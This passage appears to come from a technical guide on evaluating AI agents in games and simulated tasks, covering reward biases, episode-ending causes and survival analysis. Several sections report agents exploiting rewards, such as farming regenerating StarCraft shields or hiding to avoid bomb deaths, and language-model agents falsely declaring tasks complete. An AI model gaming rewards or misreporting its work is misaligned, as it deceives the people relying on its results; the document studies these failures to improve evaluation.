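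*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes a pair of small tasks designed to expose this. The agent can move back and forth between two states until the episode stops after ten steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode early. The reward for each step is +1 in the task EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible in the first and end it as soon as possible in the second. Of three GAIL implementations, two matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play in EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite pattern. A developer who ran only one of the tasks would have missed the bias in at least one implementation.

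Freire and colleagues also tried a method that learns rewards from comparisons between short clips of play. Its results varied from expert level to random. The implementation compared only clips of equal length, which all earned the same total reward in these tasks, so the agent kept whatever reward estimates it had started with.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call the two tendencies survival bias and termination bias. They illustrate survival bias with a hypothetical perfect discriminator that gives a reward of *R* for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent could copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate between wrong and right moves forever. It would give up the final reward of *R* but receive *R* on every second step, starting one step later. With a discount factor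 of *g*, those rewards are worth gR/(1 − g²), which exceeds *R* if *g* is above about 0.618. Developers usually set *g* close to 1, and at 0.99 the loop is worth about 50 times the reward for finishing.

They then tested several rewards in small grid worlds. In an empty room, the episode ended early only if the agent reached the goal. In another world, the episode ended when the agent opened any of four doors, but only the red door counted as success.

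| Reward | Success in the empty room | Success with four doors |
|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 93% |
| Constant and negative, ignoring the expert | 100% | 38% |
| Learned reward for the final state | 100% | 26% |
| Positive or negative, depending on *D* | 100% | 97% |

The agent with the constant negative reward learned nothing from the expert, yet it always succeeded in the empty room because the goal was the only way out. With four doors, it went to the nearest one. Jena and colleagues give its success rate there as 25 percent in their text and 38 percent in their table, both far below the 93 percent that agents reached when their negative reward depended on the expert's play.

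Episode lengths revealed both biases. Agents with positive rewards always played until the time limit. In the world with four doors, agents with negative rewards finished sooner than those whose reward could take either sign, but they opened the right door less often. Someone looking only at episode length might have thought the agents with negative rewards were more efficient. The difference in success was small, about two of the 60 episodes recorded for each method, but it was in the same direction in the other two worlds where an agent could end the episode by failing.

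*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) proposed the learned reward for the final state as a replacement for the fixed value of zero. It removes the incentive to avoid endings. According to Jena and colleagues, it did poorly with four doors because it treats all endings alike, so opening the wrong door can look as good as opening the right one.

### Shield farming in StarCraft

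The reward that led agents to let enemy shields recover in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge was simple enough to check in a few lines. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) reports that agents receive one point for each point of health or shield they remove, 10 for each enemy they kill and 200 for winning. The software then rescales these rewards so that the expected maximum for an episode is 20.

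*Value-based CTDE Methods in Symmetric Two-team Markov Game* (2022) lists a Stalker as having 80 points of health and 80 of shield, and a Zealot as having 100 and 50. In a battle against two Stalkers and three Zealots, removing all health and shields once earns 770 points, the five kills earn 50 in total, and the win earns 200. Each time a Stalker's shield recovers fully, the agents can earn another 80 points by removing it again, which is eight times the bonus for killing the Stalker. Three such recoveries offer 240 points, more than the win. The paper also states that a team must neutralise every opponent to maximise its reward, but this holds only if recovering shields do not offer more points than the remaining bonuses.

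*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) uses win rate as its official measure of success and counts a battle that reaches the time limit as a defeat. Agents that farm shields until time runs out would therefore score badly, but agents that farm for a while and then win would not.

A total reward above 20 is a useful sign of possible farming, because it can occur only if enemies have regained health or shields, but it is not proof. In one scenario, three Stalkers face five Zealots and, according to Samvelyan and colleagues, can win only by repeatedly retreating and luring the Zealots after them. The Zealots' shields may well recover during a retreat. It would be more suspicious if the agents stopped attacking a nearly dead enemy that was still within range.

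### Self-inflicted deaths in Pommerman

In Pommerman, four agents move around a small board and place bombs to clear obstacles and kill opponents. In the free-for-all version, the last survivor wins. A bomb explodes ten steps after an agent places it and can kill that agent too. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated that an agent moving at random after placing a bomb on a typical starting board would have about a 40 percent chance of dying in the explosion. In the worst case they considered, a narrow corridor, only one of nearly two million possible sequences of moves was safe.

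If an agent has a chance *x* of dying each time it uses a bomb, its chance of dying while using *k* bombs is 1 − (1 − x)^k. It might need eight bombs just to reach its opponents, and if *x* is 40 percent, it would die 98 percent of the time. Deaths soon after placing a bomb are therefore the first thing to expect.

The next prediction is that agents will stop using bombs. Gao and colleagues score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose that running out the clock counts as a draw and that an agent surviving eight bombs always wins. Using bombs then beats hiding only if the agent survives all eight more than half the time, which requires a risk of death below about 8 percent per bomb. This threshold is an indifference point in the sense of Knox and colleagues. Until an agent learns to escape that reliably, hiding is the better policy. Hiding can even win games, because opponents often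 blow themselves up, and training then reinforces whatever the surviving agent was doing.

To discourage hiding, Gao and colleagues added small rewards, including 0.001 for entering a cell the agent had not visited recently and 0.5 for killing an opponent. Agents were unlikely to wander just to collect the first reward, because Gao and colleagues trained them with a discount factor of 0.9. With that discount, endless wandering is worth at most 0.01, while a kill ten steps away is worth about 0.17. Without discounting, wandering for all 800 steps of a game might earn up to 0.8, more than a kill.

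In their first experiment, the opponents never moved or placed bombs, so the agent could win only by killing them. Agents still had a success rate of zero after five days of training, but they learned the task once the researchers added a module that blocked moves certain to lead to death. The agents without the module could have failed because they blew themselves up or because they stopped using bombs. Recording what ended each game and how many bombs the agent placed would distinguish the two.

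### Expected signatures

The table lists the pattern each incentive should produce if an agent acts on it. Not every agent will, because a learning agent may never discover the shortcut and a designer may choose not to use it.

| Incentive | Episode length | Depth | Cause of ending | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalties outweigh the bonus for finishing | Very short | Shallow | Resignation or avoidable death | Supplies mostly unused |
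| Actions cost points but failure does not | At the limit | Little or none | Step limit | Almost no change |
| A source of points never runs out | At or just below the limit | Stalls near the source | Step limit, or a late win | Score rises steadily; the source is used up and recovers repeatedly |
| Every step earns a positive reward | At the limit | May stop just short of the goal | Step limit | Health steady |
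| All endings stop the penalties equally well | Shorter than an expert's | Only as far as the nearest ending | Failure, such as a wrong door | Items needed for the task not collected |
| Ranking by median score under a shared time limit | Cut short in the best games | Lower than strong characters could reach | Resignation while healthy | Final scores cluster just above a threshold |
| Progress requires a dangerous tool | Short at first, long once the agent avoids the tool | Shallow | Self-inflicted death at first, then step limit or opponents' mistakes | Bombs or other tools unused |

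## Recording why each episode ended

Most of the patterns predicted above include a cause of ending, such as the agent resigning while its hero is healthy or play stopping at the step limit. An evaluator can look for these patterns only if the log, the file in which the evaluation software describes each episode, includes the reason play stopped. Recording the reason takes almost no effort when the episode ends, but reconstructing it later may be impossible, because a short episode with a low score looks much the same whether the agent resigned or the server crashed.

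### What to log

One row per episode is enough for most checks. The example below is an invented episode from the dungeon game with a limit of 5,000 steps.

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Seed, the number that fixes the game's random choices | 4127 | Lets someone recreate the same dungeon or give it to another agent |
| Starting conditions | Tourist; game version 1.3; instructions version 2 | Separates weak play from a hard start or faulty instructions |
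| Steps used | 1,912 | Gives the episode length and the share of the budget used |
| Limits in force | 5,000 steps; 30 minutes; three illegal moves in a row | Identifies episodes that an outside limit cut short |
| Cause of ending | Resignation | Sorts episodes into the categories below |
| Who triggered it | Agent | Distinguishes the agent's choices from events outside its control |
| State at the end | Level 2; health 14 of 15; not hungry; 310 gold; 640 points | Helps to judge whether the agent could have continued |
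| Outcome | Did not reach the bottom | Keeps the result separate from the reason for stopping |

The seed alone may not reproduce an episode, because many agents choose their actions partly at random, so the log should also include the path to a file listing every action. Evaluators should record each limit and its value, since they may change a limit halfway through a study.

The state at the end of an episode should come from the game, not from the agent's own account. NetHack, for example, notes when a hero died "while fainting". The software has to save this state before resetting the game for the next episode.

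### Seven causes that do not overlap

| Cause | When to use it | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Win | The rules of the game count the episode as won | Agent |
| Defeat | The rules count it as lost, for instance because the hero died | Opponent or game |
| Resignation | The agent stopped without claiming to have finished | Agent |
| Declared completion | The agent stopped and claimed to have finished, rightly or wrongly | Agent |
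| Forfeit | The software ended play because the agent kept making illegal moves or made no move | Evaluation software |
| Limit reached | The agent ran out of steps, time or another budget | Evaluation software |
| Technical failure | A crash, lost connection or similar fault stopped play | Equipment |

Games that allow draws need an eighth category. Episodes that end at a cap on illegal moves need a separate label from those that end at a time limit, because the agent has a different problem in each case.

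To keep the categories from overlapping, the log should record the first event that stopped play. If an agent runs out of steps, the cause is the step limit, even if the agent then claims success in a final message. If it declares success on its last permitted step, the cause is the declaration. True and false declarations belong in the same category, and the outcome field shows whether the declaration was true. An evaluator who logged true declarations as wins instead could not calculate how often the agent is right when it says it has finished.

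A single "done" signal has the same value for all seven causes. Separate termination and truncation signals identify the episodes that hit a limit, but don't distinguish between wins, defeats, resignations and declarations. Suppose two agents each win 20 of 100 games. The first loses the other 80 to its opponent, while the second resigns 50 and forfeits 30. Their win rates and "done" signals are identical, but the first agent needs to play better, and the second might improve a good deal with clearer instructions on how to enter a move.

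### How games ended in XiangqiBench

In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) recorded in unusual detail why games ended. Their benchmark, XiangqiBench, tests language models on 119 endgame positions in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In each position, Red moves first and can force checkmate, usually within nine plies (a ply is one move by one side). The model plays Red, so a bad starting position cannot explain a loss. Its opponent is Pikafish, a strong Xiangqi program.

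Twelve models played each position three times in each of two settings, for 8,568 trials. In the "Sighted" setting, they saw the board and a list of legal moves after every move, and could try sequences of moves on a copy of the board. In the "Restricted" setting, they saw the board once and then had to keep track of it from reports of each move.

The model plays Red and wins by checkmating Black or leaving Black without a legal move. It fails if Black does the same to it, if it resigns, or if the game reaches 40 plies. If a position occurs three times, the trial counts as a failed draw, unless one side has been giving check on every move, in which case that side loses. The model also forfeits if it reaches a limit within a single turn, usually three rejected commands, five consecutive replies without a command, or eight actions.

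| How the trial ended | Sighted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 178 | 78 |
| Defeat on the board | 3,124 | 2,777 |
| Resignation | 756 | 135 |
| Forfeit: too many invalid commands | 12 | 1,178 |
| Forfeit: no command | 105 | 6 |
| Forfeit: too many actions in one turn | 25 | 0 |
| Failure by repetition or perpetual check | 55 | 63 |
| Limit of 40 plies | 29 | 47 |
| Total | 4,284 | 4,284 |

Ordinary defeats account for 76.1 percent of failures in the Sighted setting and 66.0 percent in the Restricted one. Only 76 trials ended at the 40-ply limit, so a higher limit would have changed little. The median failed trial lasted six plies in the Sighted setting and four in the Restricted one, so the models were not stalling.

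#### Resignations

Resignations account for 18.4 percent of failures in the Sighted setting. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share is 40.3 percent, or about 112 games. That is more than the 79 games it won, even though its 22.1 percent win rate was the best of the twelve models.

This looks like early termination, since Gemini gained nothing by resigning. A resignation counts the same as a defeat, and the instructions told models to resign only if the position was truly lost. But a strong player may recognise a lost position sooner than a weak one. In 106 of the 119 positions, Black could force checkmate if it were Black's turn, so one slow move by Red can be fatal. The resignation rate alone can't show whether Gemini judged its positions well or gave up too soon. That requires checking the final positions with a chess program, as a later section describes.

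In the Restricted setting, resignations make up only 3.2 percent of failures. Part of the drop could be due to competing causes, since a model that forfeits on its first turn cannot resign later. This effect is small, though, since excluding all forfeits raises the share only to 4.5 percent. Models that had to remember the board may also have been slower to detect that they were losing. The two settings also used different instructions, and only those in the Sighted setting included advice on when to resign.

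#### Forfeits before the first move

Forfeits rise from 3.5 percent of failures in the Sighted setting to 28.2 percent in the Restricted one. Two models, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5, account for more than half of the Restricted forfeits. Each forfeited all but 22 of its 357 trials, 310 and 313 of them, respectively, before playing a move. Both have a win rate of zero in this setting, but a trial forfeited without a legal move gives almost no information about how well the model plays Xiangqi.

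The instructions partly caused the problem. In the Restricted setting, they described the standard opening position, while the first message showed the actual endgame. Many models evidently chose moves for the standard opening. Across all models in that setting, 70.5 percent of the moves that the software rejected on the first turn would have been legal only from the standard opening, compared with 2.6 percent in the Sighted setting.

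The contradictory instructions don't fully explain the two models' forfeits, because Gemini received the same instructions and forfeited only 0.3 percent of its trials. But noticing a contradiction is not a chess skill, so the Restricted score is poor evidence that the two models are weak players. The Sighted results are better evidence, because the two models forfeited only about 1 percent of those trials. Each won only three, all from one position, so they do seem to be weak players.

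Chai and colleagues later gave the two strongest models, Gemini and GPT-5.5, corrected instructions and tested them on positions they had already solved in the Sighted setting. Without board updates or extra commands, Gemini won 41.7 percent of these trials, up from 20.0 percent on the same positions in the original Restricted setting. GPT-5.5 won 38.1 percent, up from 9.5 percent. Much of the apparent drop in win rate from hiding the board therefore came from other features of the setting, including the faulty instructions.

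Forfeits can distort comparisons in the Sighted setting as well. Qwen 3.7 Max won 6.2 percent of its trials there but lost 25.5 percent through invalid or missing commands. Without those forfeits, its win rate would be about 8.3 percent, close to GPT-5.5's 9.0 percent, assuming the forfeited trials were about as hard as the rest. Forfeits should count when choosing a model for practical use, since a missing command is a real failure, but studies of chess skill should report the win rate both with and without them.

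#### A faulty label

The software that ran XiangqiBench also mislabelled how games ended. After each move, it was supposed to report whether the move gave check, but it tested the wrong side and always reported no check. It therefore recorded every checkmate as a stalemate. In Xiangqi, a player without a legal move loses either way, so the error did not change any winner.

The same fault disabled the rule against perpetual check, which did affect the results. The software scored every threefold repetition as a draw. When Chai and colleagues replayed the games, they found 20 in which Pikafish or its substitute had broken the rule, and they changed these to wins for the model, about 8 percent of all 256 wins. They could do this only because they had saved every move as well as the label. The correction did not undo the effect on play, since the models had received the wrong information throughout.

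### When agents decide that they have finished

Outside board games, episodes often have no rule like checkmate to end them, so agents must decide when to stop. Evaluators then need to know what the agent claimed, whether the claim was correct, and how much of its budget the agent had left.

*Benchmarking Physical Agency* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) describes WorldLeague, a set of 60 simulated robot tasks such as finding a hidden object or stacking boxes. Eight models that work with images and text each attempted every task once. An episode ended when the model declared that it was done or had used all its permitted decisions. Of the 480 episodes, 279 ended with a declaration, and only 41 of those declarations were correct. The other 201 ended when the model ran out of decisions, and none of them were successful. The table gives the figures for five of the models.

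| Model | Correct declarations | False declarations | Median share of budget used at a false declaration | Episodes that used up the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 13 | 23 | 87% | 24 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 9 | 8 | 94% | 43 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 2 | 7 | 100% | 51 |
| Gemini-Decision-1 | 1 | 54 | 19% | 5 |
| Jev-1.14.0 | 1 | 37 | 15% | 22 |

Gemini-Decision-1 and Jev usually had more than 80 percent of their budget left when they falsely declared success. The only task either completed was one whose goal was already met at the start. Kimi's false declarations typically came on the last permitted decision. Declaring success at that point gives up no further decisions, so it is weak evidence that the model took the task to be finished.

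WorldLeague scores what agents report separately from what they achieve. After each episode, the models answered questions about the scene and what had happened in it. They answered every question correctly in 347 episodes, but in 249 of these they earned no credit for the task. For example, in one episode where it scored zero, GPT-6.1-Sol correctly answered that no object had completed a valid trial. Accurate answers therefore cannot replace a check of the outcome. They also do not show that an agent knew it had failed, because many of the questions are about the scene and not the goal.

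In *BABA-Bench*, Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) looked more directly at false claims of success. Their agents act for patients in simulated cases, contacting clinics, insurers and suppliers to arrange things like a new walker. Fourteen models each attempted 47 cases three times, for 1,974 runs in total. In 1,053 runs, the agent left some required work undone. It ended 744 of these itself by calling the "finish" command, and 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The remaining 90 ended neither way, though some may have reached a separate cap of 300 model responses.

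An agent that calls "finish" also writes a summary, which may admit that work remains, so the call is not always a claim of success. Reviewers who did not know the results judged that 717 summaries clearly claimed completion. Of these, 233 (32 percent) came from runs with unfinished work. Another 34 percent of summaries reported both finished and unfinished work. In the terms used here, a "finish" that openly admits failure is closer to a resignation than to a declared completion. The reviewers' initial judgements agreed only moderately, so these counts are approximate.

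An agent that has used all 150 actions may still call "finish" once, so a log that kept only the last command would count some runs that hit the action limit as voluntary stops. Vasudevan and colleagues avoid this by putting every incomplete run that used all its actions in a separate category.

One experiment suggests why some agents stop early. Gemini 3.7 Flash left work undone in 87 of its 141 runs, always stopping before it reached the action limit. When the researchers gave it a working route through each case, that number fell to 4. It had probably been stopping because it did not know what to do next, rather than from a general tendency to quit. Raising the action limit alone would have done little to help.

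In Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, an agent that stops an episode is normally giving up. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition*, gave agents a tool called "give_up", while the software normally ended an episode once the task was complete. GPT-6 Astra stopped 460 of its 900 episodes, and only one of these was a success, in a task it had already completed. The other 459 make up 77.9 percent of its failures. In 264 of those 459 episodes, it had used no more than 100 of its 150 permitted decisions.

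GPT-6 Astra was by far the most successful of the three agents tested, completing 34.6 percent of its episodes, but an evaluator who counted only voluntary stops might conclude that it gives up too easily. It often stopped after the robot's motion-planning software had rejected the positions it requested. Huang and colleagues traced each of the 459 failures to the first error the agent did not recover from, and in 289 of them that error was a problem with physical execution. Logging the last few error messages would help to identify such cases.

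The other two agents had low success rates, 6.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 4.7 percent for Gemini-4-Argon, but their episodes ended for different reasons. Gemini stopped 829 of 900 episodes itself and used about 33 decisions per episode. DeepSeek stopped 385, ran out of decisions in 286 and ran out of simulated time in 94. Allowing more decisions or simulated time might help DeepSeek in some episodes, but it could hardly help Gemini unless Gemini also stopped fewer episodes itself.

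### Combining cause, outcome and budget

These comparisons are easier to make if the evaluator puts the cause of ending, the outcome and the share of budget used in one table. Suppose an agent has to find a key in a dungeon and then declare that it has the key. The agent is allowed up to 150 actions per episode, and the evaluator runs 200 episodes. The counts below are invented.

| Cause of ending | Budget used | Agent had the key | Agent did not have the key |
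|---|---|---|---|
| Declared completion | Less than half | 24: quick success, or a shortcut worth checking | 40: stopped without checking the result |
| Declared completion | Half or more | 18: slow success | 12: mistaken, or a last attempt as the budget ran out |
| Resignation | Less than half | 1: did not notice that it had succeeded | 22: gave up with plenty of budget left, or was truly stuck |
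| Resignation | Half or more | 0: would suggest that it lost track of the task | 8: gave up after a long attempt |
| Defeat | Less than half | 2: found the key, then took a fatal risk | 18: reckless or weak play |
| Defeat | Half or more | 4: delayed the declaration too long | 12: survived for a while but could not find the key |
| Forfeit | Less than half | 0: would suggest trouble with the command for declaring | 9: misunderstood the commands or received faulty instructions |
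| Forfeit | Half or more | 0: would suggest that it lost track of the legal moves late on | 2: lost track of the situation |
| Limit reached | All | 5: kept playing after success, perhaps to farm points | 23: slow, lost, hiding or farming |

The agent succeeded in 42 of 200 episodes, or 21 percent. A higher limit could directly help only the 28 episodes that reached it, and even if all of those became successes, the rate would rise to 35 percent. False declarations of success are a bigger problem. The agent made 52 of them, more than half of its 94 declarations, and 40 of the 52 came before it had used half its budget. The evaluator could test whether requiring the agent to check its inventory before declaring success reduces false declarations.

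Cells with one or two episodes are too small for conclusions about the agent's habits, but they are quick to check by watching the recordings. The cell for episodes that reached the limit without the key is the hardest to interpret, because it includes both an agent that searched every room and one that hid near the entrance. Depth and resource trajectories can distinguish these cases. The evaluator should choose the budget bands before looking at the results, since moving their boundaries can make early stopping look more or less common.

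Technical failures do not belong in this table because they are not results of play, but the evaluator should still report how many there were. Huang and colleagues and Vasudevan and colleagues repeated episodes that failed for technical reasons. Chai and colleagues excluded records of such episodes from scoring, and requests that failed after repeated attempts left no record, so the number of trials they began is unknown. Repeating or excluding failed episodes is reasonable if failures are random, but if long episodes are more likely to crash, both practices leave too many short ones in the data.

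## Reading episode lengths when a time limit cuts some short

Episode lengths are easy to misread. A short episode may be a quick win or an early exit, and a long one may mean careful play, farming or an agent that keeps walking into the same wall. Suppose agents C and D each play 100 episodes, win 50 of them and last 2,000 steps on average. C takes about 1,000 steps to win and about 3,000 to lose. D takes about 3,000 steps to win and resigns the other 50 episodes after about 1,000. Their win rates and mean lengths are identical, but D may be abandoning games that it could win by playing on. An evaluator can see the difference by calculating the mean length separately for each cause of ending.

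When a time limit stops an episode at step 5,000, researchers know only that it would have lasted longer. Statisticians call such an episode censored. Counting its length as 5,000 understates how long the agent lasts. Leaving it out is usually worse, because only the longest episodes reach the limit.

### Game lengths in Scrabble and Go

Episode length is easiest to interpret when every game ends the same way. Zook and colleagues simulated a simplified version of Scrabble in which the first player to reach 150 points wins. They varied the players' strength by changing how many continuations the program tried before each move, and ran 100 games for each pairing. Games averaged 26 turns between two weak players and 22 between two strong ones. Because every game ended when a player reached 150 points, a shorter game means faster scoring, which Zook and colleagues attribute mainly to longer words.

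In one card game, matches got longer as the players got stronger. The median match lasted 16 turns between weak players, 17 between moderate ones and 18 between strong ones, probably because stronger players were better at countering each other's attacks. Evaluators therefore need to find out how length relates to skill in a particular game before they treat short or long episodes as a warning sign.

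Game lengths in Go are harder to interpret because players can resign. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 games by human professionals with 200 computer tournament games between programs ranging from amateur to superhuman strength.

| | Professionals | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in moves | 218.9 | 255.3 |
| Standard deviation of length | 52.1 | 122.0 |
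| Median lead at the end, in points | 12.4 | 70.5 |

The mean game lengths differ by only 17 percent, but the programs' game lengths vary more than twice as much as the professionals'. According to Cerioli and colleagues, professionals resign once they are too far behind, while programs often play on in hopeless positions and occasionally resign very early. The large final leads fit this explanation, although mismatched opponents probably contributed too.

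Playing on after a game was decided also distorted other statistics. Cerioli and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lost more than three points compared with the best move found by KataGo, a strong Go program. Over the first 200 moves, the programs made errors on 21.0 percent of moves and the professionals on 5.0 percent. When the researchers cut each game off at the first point where either side's chance of winning exceeded 90 percent, the error rates fell to 2.1 percent for the programs and 4.4 percent for the professionals. Most of the programs' apparent errors had come from games that were already decided, where the leader could give away points and still win, and the loser tried desperate invasions. KataGo may underestimate the errors of similar programs, but that could not explain why the ranking reversed, because both comparisons used KataGo's evaluations.

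### Drawing a survival curve

A survival curve gives the estimated share of episodes that last beyond each step. The standard way to calculate one is the Kaplan-Meier method, published in 1958. It uses data from each episode up to the step where the episode ended or the time limit cut it off.

Suppose an agent plays ten episodes of a dungeon game. The researchers stop the first four at 2,000 steps if the hero is still alive, then decide that this is too short and raise the limit to 5,000 for the other six. Seven heroes die, and the limits cut off the other three episodes, two at 2,000 steps and one at 5,000. For each step at which a hero dies, the calculation goes as follows:

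1. Count the episodes still in play just before that step.
2. Work out what share of them survived it.
3. Multiply this share by the previous value of the curve, which starts at 100 percent.

| Step | Episodes still in play | What happened | Share that survived | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 1 death | 9/10 | 90% |
| 800 | 9 | 1 death | 8/9 | 80% |
| 1,200 | 8 | 1 death | 7/8 | 70% |
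| 1,600 | 7 | 1 death | 6/7 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 6 | 2 cut off | 6/6 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 4 | 1 death | 3/4 | 45% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 1 death | 2/3 | 30% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 1 death | 1/2 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 1 cut off | 1/1 | 15% |

If *d* of the *n* episodes still in play at a step end in death there, the curve is multiplied by 1 − *d*/*n*. The two episodes cut off at step 2,000 do not lower the curve, but they reduce *n* for later steps, so each later death lowers the curve more. If a death and a cut-off happen at the same step, the cut-off episode is usually still counted in *n* for that step.

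Treating censored episodes as though they had ended at the limit gives a mean length of 2,250 steps, and leaving them out gives 1,929. The area under the survival curve gives 2,575, an estimate of the mean length if every episode had the 5,000-step limit. The mean without any limit is unknown because one hero was still alive at the end. The median is 2,500 steps, where the curve first falls below 50 percent.

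Ten episodes are too few for a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the usual measure of uncertainty for these curves, gives a standard error of about 17 percentage points for the 45 percent at step 2,500. The right-hand end of the curve is the least reliable because it depends on just one or two episodes.

If all episodes have the same limit, the curve is the share of episodes still in play at each step, and it stops at the limit. The full method is useful when limits differ, but it assumes that the censored episodes would have continued much like the others still in play. This assumption is reasonable when researchers change a step limit for reasons unrelated to how the episodes are going. It is less safe when the limit is in minutes, because that may mainly cut off episodes in which a difficult situation made the agent think for longer.

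The curve can also track an event other than the end of an episode. Cerioli and colleagues plotted the share of Go games in which neither side had yet reached a 90 percent chance of winning. None of the professionals' games had reached that point by move 35, while some of the programs' games reached it soon after the opening. A curve like this can show when games were effectively over, even if play continued.

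### Hazard and stopping rules

The hazard at a step is the chance that an episode ends there, given that it has lasted until then. The fraction *d/n* in the Kaplan-Meier calculation is an estimate of it. Since few episodes end at the same step, evaluators usually calculate the hazard for bands of, say, 100 steps.

A sudden spike in the hazard suggests that something specific is ending episodes at that point. A stopping rule is easier to find when progress is measured in the same units as the rule. An agent that quits at 6,000 points may reach that score after 3,000 steps with a strong hero and 15,000 with a weak one, so its hazard per point will have a clear spike even if its hazard per step does not. The invented figures below are for an agent that stops most games at 6,000 points but lets a few promising ones run on.

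| Score | Episodes that reached this band | Episodes that ended in it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000–5,499 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 5,500–5,999 | 475 | 24 | 5% |
| 6,000–6,499 | 451 | 428 | 95% |
| 6,500–6,999 | 23 | 1 | 4% |

A histogram of final scores would reveal this rule just as well, but the hazard is more useful when few episodes reach the threshold. If only 20 of 1,000 episodes reach 60,000 points and all 20 stop there, they form a tiny bar in the histogram, but the hazard jumps to 100 percent at that score.

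A spike in episode lengths can have causes other than the agent choosing to stop, such as a dangerous monster that always guards the same place, or the evaluation software. For example, the NetHack Challenge ended episodes that had fewer than 1,000 points after 50,000 steps, which would produce a spike at step 50,000. The recorded reason each episode ended usually identifies the cause.

Gradual changes in the hazard can also mislead. Suppose half of an agent's heroes are weak, with a 10 percent chance of dying in every 100 steps, and half are strong, with a 1 percent chance. The overall hazard starts at 5.5 percent, falls to 3.5 percent after 1,000 steps and reaches 1.5 percent after 3,000. It falls because the weak heroes die first and leave mostly strong ones, even though neither kind becomes safer. Because NetHack's thirteen roles differ so much, evaluators should draw a separate curve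 for each role.

They can also estimate how the hazard depends on the situation. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, did this for agents that an observer may interrupt, such as a self-driving car whose passenger can take over. In their model, bad behaviour adds up to a total cost *C*, and the chance that the observer stops the agent at a given step is

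1/(1 + exp(b − C))

where *b* sets how patient the observer is. The agent never sees the costs, so it has to infer them from when it gets stopped. Tennenholtz and colleagues point out that every step without an interruption is evidence as well. They therefore turn an interrupted episode of 500 steps into 499 examples of the observer letting the agent continue and one of the observer stopping it.

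An evaluator could fit a similar model to resignations, using score, health and hunger to predict them. If the chance of resigning rises with score but not as health falls, expecting to lose is probably not why the agent resigns. A smooth formula may blur a sharp threshold, so it helps to look at a simple table first.

### Why quitting is not censoring

An agent's reasons for resigning are often related to how the game is going. Treating resignations as censored too, because the hero was still alive when play stopped, can therefore break the assumption that censored episodes resemble those still in play.

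Suppose 100 episodes reach step 1,000. The agent resigns 40 hopeless ones there, and the hero dies in 6 of the other 60 by step 2,000. If the evaluator treats the resignations as censored, the curve shows 90 percent survival over those 1,000 steps, although only 54 episodes are still in play. If the heroes in the 40 resigned episodes would have died by step 2,000 anyway, survival without resignations would also have been 54 percent.

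The error goes the other way if the agent quits its best games to protect its median score. Suppose it stops 40 strong heroes at step 1,000, and 30 of the 60 weaker ones die by step 2,000. Treating the stopped games as censored gives an estimated survival rate of 50 percent. If only 4 of the strong heroes would have died had the agent kept playing, the rate would have been 66 percent.

The evaluator usually doesn't know in advance why an agent quits, so there is no simple correction. It is better to count voluntary quitting as a separate cause of ending, alongside death and victory. Reaching a limit can still count as censoring when the question is how long the agent would have survived. However, a high survival curve doesn't necessarily mean good play. An agent that hides near the entrance until the step limit has a perfect survival curve, so the results should also include the share of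 episodes that reach the limit.

### Competing causes

Evaluators cannot separately interpret competing causes of death, such as combat and starvation. If an agent dies in combat, nobody finds out whether it would later have starved.

Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of starving and a 2 percent chance of dying in combat in every 100 steps, so half of its deaths are from starvation. After more training, it gets into more fights, and its chance of dying in combat rises to 8 percent while its chance of starving stays at 2 percent. With constant hazards, a cause's share of deaths is its own hazard divided by the total hazard, so starvation's share falls from 2/4 to 2/10.

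| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starving, per 100 steps | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of dying in combat, per 100 steps | 2% | 8% |
| Starvation's share of deaths | 50% | 20% |
| Starved by step 1,500, out of 1,000 heroes | 229 | 159 |
| Died in combat by step 1,500 | 229 | 635 |
| Still alive at step 1,500 | 542 | 206 |

The agent is no better at finding food, but starvation deaths have fallen in both number and share because fewer heroes live long enough to starve. Dividing starvation deaths by the total number of steps played avoids the mistake of reading this fall as an improvement, and gives 2 deaths per 10,000 steps both times.

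The Kaplan-Meier method can also mislead here. If an evaluator treats deaths in combat as censored and draws a curve for starvation alone, the curve implies that 26 percent of the trained agent's heroes starve by step 1,500, when only 16 percent do. The 26 percent figure estimates how many would starve if combat could not kill them and nothing else changed. To show what happened, the evaluator should plot the cumulative incidence, which is the share of all episodes that have ended from each cause by each step.

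### Causes of death during NetHack training

Küttler and colleagues attribute the fall in starvation among their first NetHack agents to deaths in combat, and they explain a similar fall in deaths from traps the same way. Competing causes of death would produce this pattern, but shares of deaths cannot confirm the explanation, because the agents might also have become better at eating or at avoiding traps.

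Deaths per step would help to decide. Starvation is best compared at the same stage of an episode, because a hero who starts well fed cannot starve in the first few hundred turns. If the hazard of starvation among heroes who survived to a given turn, such as 1,500, stayed the same during training, the agents had not learned to feed themselves. If it fell, they had probably learned something about food, even if combat also killed many heroes earlier.

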